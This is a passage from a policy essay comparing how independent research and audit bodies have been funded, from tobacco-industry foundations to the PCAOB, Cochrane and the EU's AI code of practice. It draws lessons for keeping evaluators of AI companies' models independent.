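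The center also paid for the 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to secondhand smoke at home and at work. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds originated the study and substantially controlled it throughout, according to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*. The study's purpose was to head off federal limits on smoking at work. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* adds that none of the publications or public presentations clearly disclosed how involved the company was.

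The study made exposure at work look low partly by combining workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not. If exposure is 10 units in offices that allow smoking and zero in an equal number that ban it, the average is 5, which understates exposure where smoking is allowed and hides how well the ban works. Barnes and colleagues calculated from the study's own data that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

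Both the council and the center closed under the 1998 legal settlement between the tobacco companies and the US states.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International tried again, with more formal safeguards. It pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which would have its own board and award its own research grants. In theory, such a long commitment makes it harder for a company to punish an unwelcome finding.

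Hardly anyone in public health accepted it. In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the US and Canada said they would not work with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco money, according to *Heated tobacco products*. A year later the foundation asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to consider working with it. The WHO refused and recommended that governments do the same, according to *Public health round-up*.

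The foundation was less independent than it first appeared. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* points out that its governing documents made the company's funding conditional on work toward stated goals that matched the company's own plans. The foundation's president appointed the board members, who earned $50,000 a year. The foundation also paid for research on heated tobacco products, which the company was introducing.

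*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* found that several literature reviews funded by the foundation relied on industry-funded studies without disclosing their funding. One systematic review did not list the studies it included. These are serious faults in reporting, though they don't prove that the conclusions were wrong.

Most critics rejected the foundation before there was much research to judge. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* approves of this and attributes the rejection entirely to the foundation's funding structure and its position as a proxy for the industry. The rejection was reasonable after decades of deception, but it meant that good research could not have rescued the foundation's reputation. Similarly, if an AI company loses the public's trust, people may not believe any arrangement it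 pays for. Philip Morris ended the pledge in 2023, about halfway through, with a final payment of $122.5 million.

### The audit regulator created after Enron

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which still lets companies pay their own auditors. The law moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling their clients most kinds of consulting and required the partner in charge of each audit to change every five years. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief had worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

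The law's main innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, which they owe even if they dislike its findings. For companies, the amount depends on market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints the board and approves its budget. The budget was about $400 million in 2025 and came from thousands of payers, so even a very large company has little financial leverage over the board.

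The board has been willing to embarrass the profession, reporting serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Still, these are poor results two decades after the reform, and they suggest inspection has not fully made up for letting companies pay their auditors. Even good auditors miss things, and Brundage and colleagues note that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

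A levy doesn't prevent conflicts of interest among a regulator's staff who may want jobs at the firms they regulate. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this in 2019. A levy also doesn't protect a regulator from legislators. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate.

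Under the law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. A similar rule could be useful for AI, because a company might accept harsher criticism on those terms than if all of it were published immediately. The drawback is that the public may never learn about a problem that the company fixed just before the deadline.

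### Organizations that refuse industry money

Cochrane, the organization that reviews medical evidence, does not let drug or device companies pay for its reviews. At least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last named, must be free of relevant financial conflicts. The rest may have such conflicts, presumably because Cochrane would otherwise lose many specialists.

Cochrane's money comes largely from governments, but in 2014 it published a review that was awkward for the British government, whose health research institute had funded the work. Britain had spent more than £400 million stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu. The review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, with no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

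However, the reviewers had waited more than three years for Roche, which makes Tamiflu, to hand over its full trial reports. Their independent funding gave them no power to make Roche cooperate, just as METR's refusal of company money gives it no right to inspect Anthropic. Cochrane's dependence on governments also left it vulnerable. In 2023 the British research institute stopped funding Cochrane's UK review groups, and many of them closed. Nobody has shown that this was a punishment for any finding.

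Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, avoids the access problem by buying what it tests in ordinary shops. It accepts no advertising and no free samples from manufacturers. Most of its income comes from members, who want accurate ratings and lose nothing when a product gets a bad review. Manufacturers can still retaliate in court. Suzuki sued in 1996 over a report that one of its cars tipped over too easily, and the case took eight years to settle. An evaluator with small reserves might have withdrawn the report.

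Consumer Reports has also made mistakes despite its independence. In 2007 it withdrew a report that most infant car seats had failed its crash tests, because the laboratory had simulated side impacts at a much higher speed than intended. Federal safety officials found the error by examining the test data, which is another reason for AI evaluators to let others check their work.

An AI evaluator can copy this approach for any released product by paying for an ordinary account under a name the company won't recognize. This also prevents the company from giving the evaluator a specially prepared version. But nobody can buy an unreleased model or the records of how a company monitors its own AI agents.

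### The plan to assign credit rating agencies

Rating agencies' favorable grades for risky mortgage bonds contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to stop issuers from choosing which agency rated their bonds first. A new board, with investors in the majority, would have assigned an agency to give each complex bond its initial rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more afterward.

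House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a requirement that the SEC study the problem. Opponents argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved and stop doing their own research. They also worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to be accurate. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but it never created the board.

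The second objection is strong if the board assigns work blindly. But Franken's plan allowed the board to consider an agency's past accuracy, and Gujarat combined random assignment of pollution auditors with checks on their readings. Nobody tested the objections on credit ratings, so the plan's defeat shows only that assignment is hard to pass into law. The agencies and the banks that issued bonds had billions of dollars at stake and good lobbyists. AI companies have both too, which is an argument for trying assignment before there is a large industry of company-paid evaluators to oppose it.

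### What the successes have in common

| Body | Who pays | Who picks the researchers or evaluators | Who controls publication | What happened when a finding hurt a payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | Its own committee and board | The institute | It published, and both sides kept paying |
| PCAOB | Compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers | The board, using its own inspectors | The board, within limits set by law | It published, and payers could not withdraw |
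| Cochrane | Mainly governments and sales of its library | Cochrane | Cochrane | It published the Tamiflu review |
| Consumer Reports | Mainly members | Its own staff | Consumer Reports | Rarely arises, because manufacturers don't pay for tests |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette makers | Scientific advisers, or lawyers for special projects | Usually the researchers, but the council under some contracts | It pressed for milder wording |
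| Center for Indoor Air Research | Cigarette makers | Scientific advisers, or company executives | Usually the researchers, sometimes with close company involvement | No clear test |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Philip Morris International | The foundation | The foundation and its grantees | No clear test |

In the four successful arrangements, a payer cannot choose the evaluator or block a report. The two older tobacco bodies had this protection for ordinary grants but let the companies avoid it when the result mattered most. A pooled fund for AI evaluation should therefore use its normal selection process for every category of work.

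The foundation funded by Philip Morris had its own board and grants process, so those features clearly aren't enough to ensure independence. It had no funder whose interests differed from Philip Morris's, and all the money for the three tobacco bodies came from tobacco companies. By contrast, the EPA and the carmakers often want opposite results, and Consumer Reports has millions of members with no shared interest in a particular car.

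The car industry provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen. In 2007 the same three companies and the parts maker Bosch founded a separate research group in Germany that had no government partner. In 2014 that group paid for an experiment meant to show how clean modern diesels were, in which monkeys breathed diesel exhaust from a Volkswagen. The car contained the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. The group closed in 2017, and its work became a scandal the next year. The same companies supported both a trusted body and a disgraced one, which suggests that the arrangement matters as well as the companies' character.

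Seven cases can't establish much more than that. They are all famous, so someone had already judged them successes or failures. The three failures come from one industry that was unusually determined to mislead people, and perhaps no arrangement would have made its money safe. The successes also differ from the failures in several ways, so nobody can tell whether HEI would have done as well with independent committees and only carmakers' money.

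### When the government pays

The Health Effects Institute (HEI)'s design depends on both EPA and industry continuing to pay, and EPA has been paying less for HEI's air pollution research. EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), but awarded $15 million for 2025 to 2030. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows EPA's air pollution grants falling from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Industry's share of the combined funding rose from 55 to 70 percent.

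EPA's total payments to HEI rose slightly in the same year because its payments for research on energy production more than doubled. But carmakers with a stake in studies of exhaust fumes now contribute more than EPA does to the program that funds those studies. HEI could protect the balance by capping industry's contribution at the government's, although every government cut would then shrink its budget.

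Other researchers lost government money completely. EPA canceled many university grants partway through in 2025, including one for a study of how heat and air pollution together affect children in New York, according to E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*. EPA also ended the contract for a report it had commissioned from the National Academies in 2023 on the combined effects of pollution and other health threats. NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA’s Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026) criticizes EPA for ending the contract without public notice or explanation.

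That account comes from groups campaigning against the decision, and it doesn't establish that EPA wanted to suppress a particular finding. The effect on the researchers was similar whatever EPA's motive. HEI had published its own report on the same subject in September 2025, so the loss of the contract did not leave the subject unstudied. This is a practical argument for having several evaluators with different funders, even if one well-funded body could work more efficiently.

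A government can also have an interest in a finding. It may want AI companies to invest in its country, or its army may already use the model under evaluation. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US institute also dropped "Safety" from its name. Both governments had changed what they wanted from their institutes. An evaluator isn't fully independent of politics if a new minister can change its mission, though the new names aren't evidence that either institute altered a result.

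### Government institutes for AI

Britain's institute is the best example of government-funded AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, several times the size of Apollo Research. An AI company can't reduce that budget. The institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering much more than government usually pays, according to a statement by the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice.

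Staff hired from the companies bring expertise, but also friendships and perhaps shares they can't sell yet, so the institute would need the same recusal rules as a private evaluator. Like METR, it also needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models, but Parliament could remove that need by giving it a legal right of access. Brundage and colleagues add that governments publish little about their AI evaluations, although Britain publishes more than most, and that a secret evaluation gives the public no reason to trust a model.

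### A fund that AI companies pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, then roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would be reassigned to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

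The fund would make it much harder for a company to punish its evaluator. Suppose five companies each contribute $30 million and an evaluator receives $6 million from the fund. If the company being evaluated had hired the evaluator directly, it could withdraw the whole $6 million. If it left the fund and the fund cut every evaluator's payment by the same percentage, the evaluator would lose $1.2 million.

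The proposed formula is based on capital spending, which covers data centers that a company owns but not computing power that it rents. Google would pay a great deal, while a company that rented most of its computers could pay very little even if its model were equally dangerous. Charging for all spending on computing power, owned or rented, would be fairer.

A more serious problem is that every company in the fund would benefit from lenient standards. OpenAI might welcome a harsh report on a competitor like Google, but all the companies would save money if evaluators asked for less. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recruit the first companies and provide the first money. Contributions would apparently be voluntary, so the companies could together threaten to stop paying if the fund became too strict. Philanthropists could contribute too, but the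 fund would be closer to HEI's design if a government or a group of insurers paid half.

The Forum already has an AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started in 2023 with a little over $10 million. It gives research grants and does not assign evaluators to companies. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran it at first, but the Forum now manages it directly. Nothing suggests that the companies have misused the fund, but after only about two years it lost the independent management that Koivula and Tlaie wanted to copy. A larger fund should write independent management into its founding agreement so that its members can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

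### A compulsory levy

A law could require the same payments, so that companies could not threaten to leave. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* recommends independent funds that industry must pay into, as a partial solution to biased research on workplace and environmental hazards. At the 0.05% rate Koivula and Tlaie suggest, a levy on $400 billion of AI spending would be a small cost to the companies and would raise $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of Britain's institute.

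An AI levy would fall on far fewer companies than the PCAOB's does. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its strictest rules. One company might therefore pay a third of the levy. It couldn't legally withhold the money, but it could lobby for a lower rate or a weaker board. Fixing the rate for five or more years would limit how often it got the chance. The law should also specify who chooses the evaluators, because a levy that reimbursed companies for evaluators of their own choice would not solve the main problem.

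### Licensed auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of private auditors with several layers of supervision. An accreditation program would certify auditors at different levels and for different specialties. A nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB would sit above the program as an "auditor of auditors." It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors.

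Each audit would also have one of four assurance levels, so that readers know how strong a conclusion it can support. The first level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. The second uses more confidential information and examines the whole company. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Even without the rest of the system, these labels would stop a company from presenting a brief test as a full audit.

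The proposal is less definite about who should pay auditors. It lists insurers, a regulator's pool, businesses that use AI in sensitive work, and an industry levy as possible sources, and describes insurers and regulators as especially promising. It recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Without such an arrangement, licensing would leave auditors dependent on their clients, as Arthur Andersen, a licensed auditor, was when it approved Enron's accounts.

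Licensing also depends on a credible threat to revoke licenses. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If three firms were qualified to audit OpenAI and two already worked for its competitors, a regulator would hesitate to revoke the third's license. Licensing would work better after the field had grown, and a levy or pooled fund could pay for that growth. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that might want licenses, so people without such a stake should write the final rules.

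### The EU's conditions for outside evaluators

The EU has gone furthest in writing independence into official rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports discussions during drafting about removing outside evaluation, which the final version made mandatory for companies that sign.

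The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires an evaluator to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control, with contract terms and a conflict of interest policy to protect that freedom. The company must provide adequate access, information and computing power. It may not store or analyze the evaluator's tests without permission, which helps stop it from training a model to pass them. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

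These conditions are stricter than those of AEF-1, which forbids control by the evaluated company but handles many other ties through disclosure. They still leave some cases open. The chapter doesn't state how much income from a company amounts to financial dependence, so a small evaluator that gets 30 percent of its fees from Google could argue that it qualifies. If needing a company's permission to see its systems counted as operational dependence, hardly any evaluator would qualify. The definition also doesn't mention donors who own the company's shares, or ties to its competitors.

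Companies can avoid an outside evaluation if a new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. They can also avoid it if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but the company has little reason to look hard because it runs the search and judges the candidates.

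The appendix on outside evaluations gives evaluators access and time, but no right to publish. The company also appoints the evaluator and presumably pays it, so it could satisfy the definition of independence and still choose the most lenient qualified evaluator. The EU's AI Office, which already plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, could largely prevent this by picking the evaluator at random from those with high enough scores. It would then also know whether a company that reported finding no qualified evaluator had turned one down.
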